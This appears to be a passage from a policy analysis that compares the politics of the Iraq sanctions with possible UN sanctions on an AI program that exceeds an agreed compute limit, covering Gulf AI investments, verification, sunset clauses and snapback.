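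### Did the sanctions work?

Both sides of this debate rely on the Duelfer report. The White House (2004) stressed Saddam Hussein's intention to rearm once the sanctions ended. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, stressed that he had not restarted his weapons programs while the sanctions constrained him. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns what Iraq might have done later and the second concerns what it had done by 2003.

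The Duelfer report's claim that Iraq was "within striking distance" of a de facto end to sanctions by the end of 1999 is only partly right. The Council had just removed the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell, so the embargo no longer did much to restrict exports. But the UN still controlled most of the oil money. Based on the inquiry's estimates of Iraqi production and consumption, about 92 percent of the oil that left Iraq in 1999 went through the Programme. The sanctions were eroding, as the report says, but the share was still about 75 percent in 2002, after the Syrian pipeline had reopened and retroactive pricing had cut legal sales.

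Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American scholars of sanctions, argued in *Containing Iraq* that the sanctions had worked and that critics had overlooked this. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, they credited sanctions with making Iraq accept inspections, winning concessions on issues such as the border with Kuwait, keeping Iraq from rebuilding its defenses and blocking imports it needed for banned weapons.

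The claims about rebuilding and imports are the most convincing, because Iraq had plenty of oil but had not rebuilt its arsenal by 2003. The claim about inspections does not hold for the four years when Iraq refused them. Sanctions were also not the only cause of Iraq's disarmament. The Duelfer report says that Iraq's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", the year of the coalition's bombing and the first inspections.

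In August 1999, Cortright and Lopez argued in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* that the sanctions should be suspended because they had already achieved their aims and their harm far outweighed the current gains. This is consistent with their 2004 article, since a policy can succeed and still do too much harm. But the 2004 article credits sanctions with containing Iraq, including in the years after Cortright and Lopez called for a suspension. If they were right in 2004, their advice in 1999 was riskier than it looked, and so was France's proposal that year to end the oil embargo.

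James Dobbins, a former American diplomat, also judged the Programme favorably, arguing in *'Oil for Food' Worked* (2004) that it had met both its aims, feeding Iraqis and preventing rearmament. Council members said much the same when the Volcker inquiry reported in September 2005, according to the United Nations, though they were judging their own work.

Demetrius Perricos, the chief UN weapons inspector in 2004, objected to the assumption that ending sanctions would have freed Saddam Hussein to rearm. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* quotes his argument that the Security Council's resolutions required open-ended monitoring after sanctions ended. He was right about the resolutions, but Iraq had refused monitoring for four years while under sanctions. It is hard to see why Iraq would have accepted monitoring once sanctions ended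 unless someone had threatened force.

Saddam Hussein may also have held back from rearming because he expected the sanctions to end. *Regime Strategic Intent* says that starting any weapons program would have risked the progress Iraq had made in eroding them. That progress included French, Russian and Chinese support. The split weakened the sanctions, but it may also have given him a reason to hold back, since he would probably have lost that support if he had been caught rearming.

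### What if the three had stayed firm?

If a united Council had stopped every surcharge, every kickback and all of the oil trade with Syria, Iraq would have lost about $4.9 billion, a little under half of its illegal income during the Programme. That figure greatly overstates the split's effect, because the United States and Britain could have put overpriced contracts on hold on their own, and Syria might have ignored the Council, as Iraq's other neighbors did. Jordan and Turkey would presumably have kept buying, since Washington tolerated their trade, which brought Iraq about $4.2 billion.

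If all five permanent members had voted for resolution 1284, Iraq might have let the inspectors back in before 2002. But it would have had no better reason to expect relief, because the United States could still have blocked any suspension of the sanctions. The United States, too, would have had to change its position for the five to agree on terms that Iraq could believe.

If inspectors had returned earlier, they would have found no large arsenal to destroy, but they could have spent two or three years collecting evidence that the weapons were gone. The American and British governments would then have had that evidence before they decided to invade.

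## What if a permanent member had money in a sanctioned AI program?

The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on an AI program, and no treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system may be. Suppose states agreed on such a limit, a government or a company it backed broke the limit, and the Council considered sanctions. How much we could infer from the Iraq case about what would happen next would depend mostly on whose program it was.

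### When the program belongs to a permanent member

Most leading AI programs are American or Chinese. If one of them broke the limit, its own government could veto the sanctions. The UN Charter requires a Security Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but that rule does not cover sanctions. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. The United States, the European Union and other governments then imposed sanctions without the Council.

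We can learn little from Iraq about such a case. France, Russia and China were trying to loosen existing sanctions on a country that had no veto. If the United States or China vetoed sanctions on its own program, there would be no UN sanctions to loosen. Other governments could still refuse to sell chips to the program, and some might cheat for commercial reasons, but none could veto the others' refusals.

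Iraq is more relevant to a program in a country without a veto that depends on foreign chips, data centers or capital. Even then, a permanent member with money in the program might veto sanctions at the start. In 1990 the Soviet Union and France voted for the embargo even though Iraq owed them billions of dollars, but nobody could dispute that Iraq had just occupied Kuwait. A developer that trained a model beyond an agreed limit would leave much less public evidence, so a permanent member that wanted to protect its companies could say the breach was unproven and veto the sanctions. Once sanctions were in force, another permanent member could use the reverse veto to keep them there.

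It may also be unclear whose program it is. American companies are partners in the largest AI project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the US government might treat sanctions on that project as sanctions on the United States.

### American chips and data centers in the Gulf

The Gulf states' AI projects are useful examples because their costs and foreign partners are public and the American financial interest in them is already large. Nobody has accused these projects of breaking an international limit.

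In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called the campus the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project, with partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

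So far, builders have finished only the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned total, and G42's data center company is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. After Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites and may put some of them underground.

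The $30 billion is the cost of the whole first phase, so the American stake is smaller. That stake consists largely of chip sales, fees and access to the finished computing power. An American company that had already delivered its chips and been paid would lose only future business if the Council imposed sanctions.

Humain, a Saudi state company, plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns 51 percent of it and the state oil company, Aramco, owns 49 percent. In November 2026 Humain obtained $667 million from another Saudi state fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A month earlier it had expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an American customer Humain did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI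 computing plan* (2026)). At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 million per megawatt, that expansion would cost about $2.5 billion, much of it for Nvidia's hardware.

MEED reported in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) that construction has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. Amazon is investing separately in Saudi Arabia, and ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts the planned investment at $5.3 billion and the opening in December 2026. Sanctions would threaten Amazon's investment more directly than Nvidia's past sales, because Amazon can recover the money only by serving Saudi customers for years.

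### Emirati money in France and the United States

France's best-known AI project with the UAE is in France, so it is not a French stake abroad. The Emirati investment fund MGX, France's state investment bank, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia are funding a €50 billion ($58 billion) campus at Fouju, a village near Paris. The first phase should be ready in 2028. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May 2026, and Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* describes residents still arguing over the plans in June.

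If the Council imposed sanctions on the UAE's AI program, the French campus could lose one of its main investors. France would therefore have a reason to object even if no French company had sold anything to the program.

American AI companies have taken Emirati money too. MGX helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and it joined a $20 billion round for xAI, though it contributed only part of each total. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares by 19 November 2026, after Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic more than once (Zawya, *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*).

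G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus, was a founding partner of MGX. Sanctions on G42 might therefore affect MGX, which owns shares in several of the leading American AI companies. They could freeze those shares and keep MGX out of later funding rounds.

### Huawei's search for customers

China's stakes are mostly in possible future deals. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's AI chips for a state project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, noted that Malaysia had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. The whole project would cost less than 2 percent as much as Stargate UAE.

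Malaysia's choice matters more than its price suggests because it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to a Ukrainian-language account of the same news, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). American officials had warned Malaysia the year before against buying the Chinese chips. Huawei is also competing to build an AI data center for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration has been preparing a rival bid. In Latin America, where Huawei already sells cloud services, it is only considering using its own AI chips (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

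Huawei may soon have more to offer. It plans to start selling its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, although its products still trail Nvidia's best (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)).

| Project or holding | Reported value | Stage in late 2026 | Permanent member's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | $30 billion | First 200 megawatts built, not yet running | American chip sales and access to computing power |
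| Amazon's Saudi cloud region | $5.3 billion | Due to open in December | American investment |
| Campus at Fouju | $58 billion | First phase due in 2028 | Emirati money in a French project |
| MGX's shares in Anthropic | About $20 billion of unrealised gain | Publicly traded | Emirati money in an American company |
| Malaysia's state AI project | $494 million | No supplier announced | Possible Chinese chip sales |

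American companies had fairly little business to lose in Iraq, but they would probably have the most to lose in a dispute over a Gulf AI program. China would have much less to lose, because the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. If Washington let sanctions begin and later wanted to end them, China or Russia could use the reverse veto to keep them in force. If the program were built on Huawei's chips instead, China would have more to lose than the United States, roughly as it did in Iraq.

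### Comparing the stakes with GDP

Dividing a country's financial stake by its GDP seems an obvious way to compare Iraq with a present-day project. Russia told the UN in August 2000 that Iraq owed it more than $7.8 billion. Russia's GDP was about $196 billion in 1999, so the debt came to about 4 percent of GDP. The Paris Club's lower figure of $3.5 billion would make it 1.8 percent.

The $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE is about 5.5 percent of the Emirati economy, which produced roughly $550 billion a year before the war with Iran.

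| Stake | Compared with | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's debt to Russia, $7.8 billion | Russia's economy, 1999 | 4.0% |
| The same debt, $3.5 billion by the Paris Club's count | Russia's economy, 1999 | 1.8% |
| Stargate UAE, $30 billion | The UAE's economy | About 5.5% |
| Stargate UAE, $30 billion | The American economy | About 0.1% |

The Russian and Emirati shares aren't directly comparable, though they look similar, because Russia was a permanent member deciding how to vote, while the UAE would be the country under sanctions. The UAE's 5.5 percent share is some indication of how hard it would fight for the project. The American share, which is the one we would use to predict the American vote, is tiny. The United States might still care a great deal, because it used access to its chips to draw the UAE away from China, and the cost of a data center doesn't reflect the value of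 doing so.

The Russian figure is also less reliable than it looks. The ruble collapsed in August 1998, which roughly halved Russia's GDP in dollars. At the end of 1997, the debt with interest was about $6.9 billion and GDP was about $405 billion, so the share was only 1.7 percent. The share more than doubled in two years, but there was no comparable change in Russia's policy, since it had wanted the sanctions lifted since at least 1994.

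Federal revenue may be a better measure than GDP, since the Russian treasury would have collected the debt. Revenue in 1999 was only about $25 billion, so the $7.8 billion debt equaled nearly a third of it. But Russia had little chance of being paid in full. When it settled in 2008, it gave up more than nine-tenths of its claim. At that rate, the debt was worth less than $800 million in 1999, or about 0.4 percent of GDP.

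Stargate UAE's $30 billion price also overstates the gain to suppliers, because much of it pays for equipment, on which they earn only their margin. But, as with Russia's profits from Iraqi oil, the gain goes to a few recipients with political influence, in this case large companies with easy access to senior officials in Washington.

### Iraq's methods in an AI program's hands

Russia could not collect its debt while the UN controlled Iraq's income. A permanent member would be in the same position if its banks or suppliers had lent money to a data center that could repay them only by selling computing power. The Gulf projects are unlikely to create such a debt because their sponsors are rich. The $667 million for Humain came from the Saudi state, which would bear the loss if Humain could not repay it. A poorer country such as Egypt is more likely to buy on credit. Chinese state banks have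 often lent to Huawei's customers abroad, and a large loan for an AI data center would give China much the same interest in lifting sanctions that Russia had.

Iraq also promised foreign companies oilfields to develop once the sanctions ended. A government whose AI program was under sanctions could similarly promise orders for the unbuilt parts of a campus to companies from whichever permanent member helped it, and the promise would cost nothing until the sanctions ended. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the remaining 4 gigawatts would come to $120 billion if each cost as much as the first.

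Companies would probably value such a promise less than Lukoil valued West Qurna. Lukoil knew roughly how much oil the field held, but a chip company could not know which of its products the customer would want in five years, or whether a competitor would make a better one by then. Land and an electricity connection would keep their value longer, so the offer might appeal more to developers and energy companies than to chip makers.

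Iraq could do favors for individual buyers only because the Council let it choose who bought its oil. A sanctioned AI program could do the same only if an exemption let it sell computing power and choose its customers. It could then easily reserve cheap capacity for a friendly company, which could resell it. Reserving capacity is already normal business. Varghese reports that Mistral will have priority access to the computing power it is planning with MGX and the French state bank.

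Such favors might be harder to detect than Iraq's. Oil has a published market price, so the UN's overseers could see when Iraq sold its crude for less. The price of computing power depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and its guarantees, and companies usually keep these terms private. The buyer also receives the service over the internet, so there is no port where an inspector could watch the loading.

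In 2001 Iraq threatened to cut off Russia's contracts if Russia accepted smart sanctions. Abu Dhabi could likewise threaten to withhold money from American and French AI companies. The sums would be far larger than in Iraq. MGX's first fund has $49 billion of commitments, while Russian companies signed at most about $2 billion of import contracts with Iraq every six months. But an AI company can look for other investors, and Anthropic can now sell shares to the public. Threatening to pull out of the Fouju campus might work better, because a half-built data center is harder to refinance.

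So far the pressure has gone mainly the other way, from the permanent member to the country that wants AI technology. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to invest in American data centers and cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Iraq could influence its customers because many traders wanted discounted oil, but very few companies make advanced AI chips, so the country that needs them is in the weaker position.

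That could change if Huawei becomes a serious alternative. In 1997 Iraq was discussing the same oilfields with both Russian and Chinese companies. The American bid in Egypt suggests that a government can already use one supplier's interest to attract another. A program facing sanctions could offer its business to both Washington and Beijing, although it would risk losing its current supplier.

### Hardware that ages

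The oil at West Qurna was still there when Lukoil began commercial production in 2014, seventeen years after it signed its first contract. An AI chip loses most of its commercial value in about five years, because newer chips do much more work with the same electricity. If chips and servers account for two-thirds of Stargate UAE's cost and last five years, each idle year would waste about $4 billion.

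The owners of a closed data center would therefore want relief quickly. France and Russia could wait for years because delay did not destroy the oil they hoped to develop. An AI investor could save the most in the first months, and by the fifth year the hardware would hardly be worth a diplomatic dispute. Chip suppliers, however, would benefit from delay, because the more the old equipment aged, the bigger the replacement order they could expect when the sanctions ended.

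Aging hardware would also make the sanctions more effective. Iraq's oil reserves kept their value, and it could resume exports at any time. But an AI program that could not buy new chips would fall further behind its competitors each year, even if smugglers brought in some.

### Models that can be copied

Sanctions could stop an AI program from buying chips to train its next model, but they could not take away a model it had already trained. A trained model is a set of computer files, so the program could send a copy to a data center in a friendly country, and a foreign partner might already have one.

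A stake in an AI program would affect a permanent member's interests in ways that oil never did. If the member's companies had a copy of the model, they could keep using it under the sanctions, so they would have less reason to campaign for relief. But they would also have less reason to welcome inspectors trying to trace every copy.

The Council would find it very hard to agree that such a program had disarmed. UNSCOM could count destroyed missiles, but the Council still argued for years about what Iraq might be hiding. Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Inspectors could at most check how a country uses its large computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine ways to do this for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Chips could record their own activity, and separate devices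 could measure the chips' power use or read the data passing between them.

They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance at that scale, but that a determined state could evade the technical checks until researchers make much more progress. Staff interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence would need less preparation. UN inspectors in Iraq depended on similar sources, and Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 showed how much one insider could reveal. If the Council put sanctions on an AI program soon, its members would probably have to judge compliance from incomplete evidence of this kind. A member with money in the program could accept a lower standard of proof than its opponents, as Russia did over Iraq's nuclear file in 1997.

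Smaller uses would be even harder to police. Running a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a program might keep using its most dangerous model on a cluster too small for the inspectors to notice.

### A supplier that can stop the program

A chip supplier can already refuse to sell new equipment, repair the old or provide software updates, and it may one day be able to do more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring licenses for AI chips and designing large clusters to shut down, remotely or automatically, when they exceed a set limit. It acknowledges that much of the hardware for this is not ready for use.

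If an AI program ran on licensed chips, the supplier's government might be able to stop it in days without a vote in the Council. Russia had no such control over Iraq's oil wells. The United States could slow repairs to Iraq's oil industry by blocking spare parts in the 661 Committee, but that took months to have an effect. The chip supplier's government could also quietly renew the licenses while supporting sanctions in public. Enforcement could therefore depend most on the permanent member with the largest commercial stake.

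A permanent member's chip companies would not want it to disable chips they had sold abroad. If Nvidia's chips stopped working in Abu Dhabi, customers in other countries would have a good reason to buy from Huawei, and a shutdown of Huawei's chips would likewise help Nvidia. Baker and colleagues also warn about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse less likely, but it could also give a member with commercial interests another chance to block enforcement.

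### An investor with reason to be afraid

France, Russia and China had little reason to fear that Iraq would attack them, so opposing the sanctions seemed fairly safe. An AI program, however, might endanger the countries that had invested in it. Baker and colleagues mention systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and systems that humans can no longer control. They argue that dangers this severe can lead even rivals to cooperate, as has happened in arms control.

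If Chinese leaders believed a program running on Huawei's chips posed such a danger, a sale worth a few hundred million dollars would be a poor reason to protect the program. This is probably the strongest reason to expect commerce to matter less than it did with Iraq.

But it works only if the government believes in the danger, and experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. A permanent member whose engineers worked on the program might think it understood the risks better than the Council did. It might also want the program's results for its own military or companies. Fear of falling behind a rival could push it to protect the program, even if it thought the program was dangerous.

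### The civilian case for relief

Iraq's supporters could point to dirty water, power cuts and what most people then believed was a sharp rise in child mortality. The backers of an AI program might point to hospitals and schools that relied on it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If the country came to depend on the campus for diagnoses or teaching, closing it would hurt people who had nothing to do with the breach.

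This argument would be weaker than Iraq's in one respect, because people need clean water to survive, while hospitals and schools managed without such systems until very recently. The argument would grow stronger the longer a country relied on the systems. Aid would also be easier to deliver. A foreign company could provide the same medical or teaching service from a data center abroad, so the sanctioned program would not need any new chips.

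The government might refuse that offer. Malaysia's project is meant to give the country more control over its national data, and a state that felt strongly about this would not want to send its medical records to a foreign company, especially while under sanctions. Its leaders might also fear, as Iraq's did when they refused the first oil-for-food offers, that relief for civilians would weaken the case for ending the sanctions.

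If the Council let the data center stay open for civilian work, the program could use the same chips to run a hospital's software and to train a forbidden model. The 661 Committee faced this problem with only some goods, and could safely let wheat through. Someone would have to monitor how the program used the chips, and the government asking for relief would control both access to the building and the health statistics that supported its request.

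## Which rules would limit the influence of commercial stakes?

Rules can change what happens when Security Council members disagree and limit what a sanctioned government can offer its supporters, but no rule can prevent a permanent member's companies from having something to lose from sanctions. The Council has tried several such rules since the 1990s. None has been tried on an AI program, so any estimate of their drawbacks there is partly guesswork.

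### Time limits

By 2000 many governments were tired of sanctions that a single reverse veto could keep in force forever. The Security Council had urged governments in 1999 to stop selling arms to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war with each other, as the preamble to *Security Council resolution 1298 (2000) on the situation between Eritrea and Ethiopia* (2000) recalls, but had not required it. In May 2000 it banned the sales, but only for twelve months. Over the next ten months the Council also put end dates on sanctions against the Taliban, Liberia and diamonds from Sierra Leone. Oette's article on the new practice has "Never again!" in its title, but in January 2002 the Council renewed the sanctions on the Taliban and al-Qaeda with no end date.

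If the Iraq embargo had had a time limit, or sunset clause, France, Russia or China could have ended it by vetoing a single renewal.

The embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea was an easy first trial. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, the two countries signed a peace agreement in December 2000, and the embargo ended the next May, when the Council acknowledged the agreement in a presidential statement. The Arms Control Association noted that states with earlier weapons contracts in the region stood to benefit, but the peace was a good enough reason to let the embargo end.

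Mali was a harder case. In August 2023 thirteen Council members voted to renew sanctions on people who had obstructed a peace agreement there, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions lapsed. Mali's military rulers had asked for the sanctions to end, and they were also paying Wagner, a Russian mercenary company. UN experts monitoring the sanctions had reported abuses by the army and its foreign partners. Russia may have been respecting Mali's wishes or protecting Wagner, but under a sunset clause its veto ended the sanctions either way.

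Sanctions have become harder to renew even when no permanent member uses its veto. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned before 2025 that the United States and its allies might struggle to find the nine votes needed for contentious sanctions. In May 2025 the Security Council renewed the arms embargo on South Sudan with exactly nine votes.

A one-year limit on sanctions would suit an AI program with an ally among the Council's permanent members. The program's owners would lose the use of their chips for a year and could then expect that ally to veto a renewal. A three-year limit would be a more serious penalty because it would use up more than half of the hardware's commercial life, but it would also be harder to get through the Council.

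David Caron, who coined the term "reverse veto", suggested that the original resolution could allow a set majority to end the sanctions, with no veto, so that neither side would have the advantage. The Security Council used a similar rule for the UN Compensation Commission, which awarded $52.4 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The same fifteen governments sat on the commission's governing council, but nine votes could decide most questions and nobody had a veto. However, sharing out Iraq's money was less contentious than deciding whether to trust Iraq, and the United States would hardly have accepted such a rule for the embargo itself.

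### Snapback and Iran

The snapback in resolution 1284 never took effect, because Iraq never earned the suspension of sanctions that it was meant to reverse. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave the device a real trial. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously that July, lifted most UN sanctions on Iran but let any participant in the agreement bring them back:

1. A participant notified the Council that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement.
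2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the resolution failed, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions returned.

The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by making the complaint and then vetoing the resolution. Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return, which made it easier for Washington to grant relief. Iran also got better terms than Iraq had been offered, because its relief did not need renewing every 120 days. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

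The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. The attempt failed because thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, held that the United States was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany had a better claim when they began the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

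Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Russia also maintains that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

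The snapback had restored a sanctions committee and authorized a panel of experts to report on violations. A year later, the committee was still not working. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) describes an attempt to revive it on 10 September 2026, a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Council. A week later, eleven members voted for an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which was due to run out on 26 September, but Russia and China vetoed it. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the panel had never started work because the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed.

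The sanctions, which freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals and missile development, remain in force, but governments that consider them void are unlikely to enforce them. France has said it will study other ways to ensure enforcement. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one the United States and its allies set up for North Korea after a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on that country.

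Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said that Russia and China vetoed the panel because it "would have shined the light" on their own prohibited dealings with Iran. She may be right, but a government that considered the sanctions illegal would have opposed the panel anyway. China bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war that began in early 2026, but the UN sanctions do not ban that trade, so the purchases do not settle whether she is right.

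An AI case would have the same weakness. If sanctions on a Gulf program snapped back and Washington called the process invalid, American companies could keep supplying the program. Thirty days is also long enough to deliver many chips. Resolution 2231 protected contracts signed before the sanctions returned, as long as the work complied with the agreement and the earlier resolutions. This made it safer to invest in Iran, but in an AI case the same protection would reward whoever ordered the most hardware before the deadline. The Council could exclude chips from the protection, but suppliers would then probably demand payment in advance, and sanctions relief would be worth less to the country that received it.

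### Exit conditions that inspectors can measure

The vague exit terms in resolutions 687 and 1284 let the United States withhold relief without openly abandoning resolution 687, and let Russia tell Baghdad that relief was close. They also helped the permanent members get resolution 1284 adopted, so more precise terms might have prevented its adoption.

An AI limit could be easier to define. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A sanctions resolution could use the same units. It could list the data centers a program had to open to inspectors and the chips it had to give up, and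 then require a year of clean inspections.

These numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computation. Someone would therefore need the power to lower the limit, but a government that wanted the sanctions to last could use that power to keep lowering it. Experts also disagree on the initial limit. The proposals reviewed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference.

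The Council could reduce this problem by fixing the exit terms on the day it imposed the sanctions. Any later change to the general limit would apply to every country but would not delay relief for the one under sanctions. The chief inspector could certify that the program had met the terms. The inspector would then come under great pressure, as Richard Butler did in 1998, and certification would not solve the problem of hidden copies.

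### Taking away the choice of customers

The Volcker inquiry traced much of Iraq's influence to its freedom to choose its trading partners. The simplest remedy would have been for the UN to auction each month's oil. Iraq would then have had no allocations to hand out, and the money that went to middlemen would have gone into the UN account. Iraq sold about 3.4 billion barrels under the Programme, so every ten cents a barrel recovered would have added about $340 million.

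The UN already did most of the buying for the Kurdish north, so Baghdad could not use those contracts to reward its friends. But Iraq had refused oil sales on the UN's earlier terms and might have refused an auction too. Taking the choice away from Baghdad would also have increased the incentive to bribe UN officials. Benon Sevan received Iraqi oil allocations even though he had no power to choose the buyers.

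The remedy would matter for an AI program only if the Council allowed some civilian trade. An independent operator could then auction the spare computing power, with published prices and a limit on how much any one customer could buy. It would have to check what customers did with the chips, which many would dislike. Computing contracts also vary much more than cargoes of crude oil, so the highest bid would not always be the best.

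Chip purchases would be harder to keep neutral, because whoever wrote the technical requirements could decide in advance whether Nvidia or Huawei won the sale. Letting civilians use AI services from abroad would avoid the choice between chip suppliers.

The same principle should apply to permission to trade. If independent experts had decided which goods to approve from the start, under fixed rules and deadlines, Washington would have had far fewer blocked contracts to bargain with in 2001 and 2002.

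### Disclosure and compensation

Council members do not have to declare their companies' interests in a country before they vote on sanctions. A disclosure rule could require each government to list contracts, loans and shareholdings above a certain size, including the sanctioned country's investments in companies based in the voting member's country. The United States would then have to list Emirati investments in American AI firms as well as American chip sales in the Gulf.

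Disclosure would be easy to require, but Iraq suggests that it would not change many votes. Newspapers had reported the Russian debt and the main oilfield deals by 1997, and no government changed its position as a result. The oil allocations to politicians and parties were secret, however. If Russia had been required to publish its energy ministry's list of buyers in 1999, the companies on it would have had to explain who was behind them. A government could still leave out private payments that it did not know about or chose not to investigate.

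The Council's nearest equivalent is the expert panel, which names companies and governments that break sanctions. The panel on North Korea had been reporting on the country's arms trade with Russia before Russia ended the panel. Panels usually need renewing every year, even when the sanctions have no end date, so a government that fears exposure can end the panel and leave the sanctions in place. Having each panel last as long as the sanctions would prevent this.

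Compensation would address the commercial stake directly. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a country with special economic problems caused by sanctions the right to consult the Security Council, but does not entitle it to money. Twenty-one countries invoked the article over the Iraq embargo. Western and Gulf governments gave large sums to Jordan, Egypt and Turkey. The UN Compensation Commission generally refused claims for losses caused by the embargo.

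Some losses are easier to cover than they look because the seller can find another buyer. In 2015 France cancelled the sale of two helicopter carriers to Russia because of the conflict in Ukraine. It refunded about €950 million and then sold both ships to Egypt for roughly the same amount. Undelivered AI chips would probably be even easier to resell while demand is high. A half-built data center would be harder to resell because its owner can't move the building or the power lines.

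Claims on a compensation fund would need a strict limit, because governments might count all their lost sales as losses, as Russia seems to have done over Iraq. The fund could reimburse only what companies had spent before a cut-off date, not expected profits. Without the cut-off date, companies could sign risky contracts with a suspect program and have the fund cover their losses. It is also unclear who would pay. Other governments might be willing to compensate Huawei for a project the size of Malaysia's, but they might not for one the size of the Abu Dhabi campus. A fund also couldn't compensate a government for losing an ally or falling behind a rival.

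### What draft AI agreements do about a breach

All these rules assume that the Security Council is in charge, as do some draft AI treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have governments report to the Council anyone suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. The draft sets out no procedure for sanctions and leaves enforcement largely to national measures and to an agency that governments would negotiate later. A permanent member with money in the program could veto any action the Council proposed in response to a report. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about nuclear cases, where the veto lets permanent members shield themselves or their allies.

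A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California would mostly bypass the UN Security Council. It would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff.

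A government that suspected a breach would first ask the other side to explain, and would get an answer within five days. It could then take the case to the Executive Council. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers.

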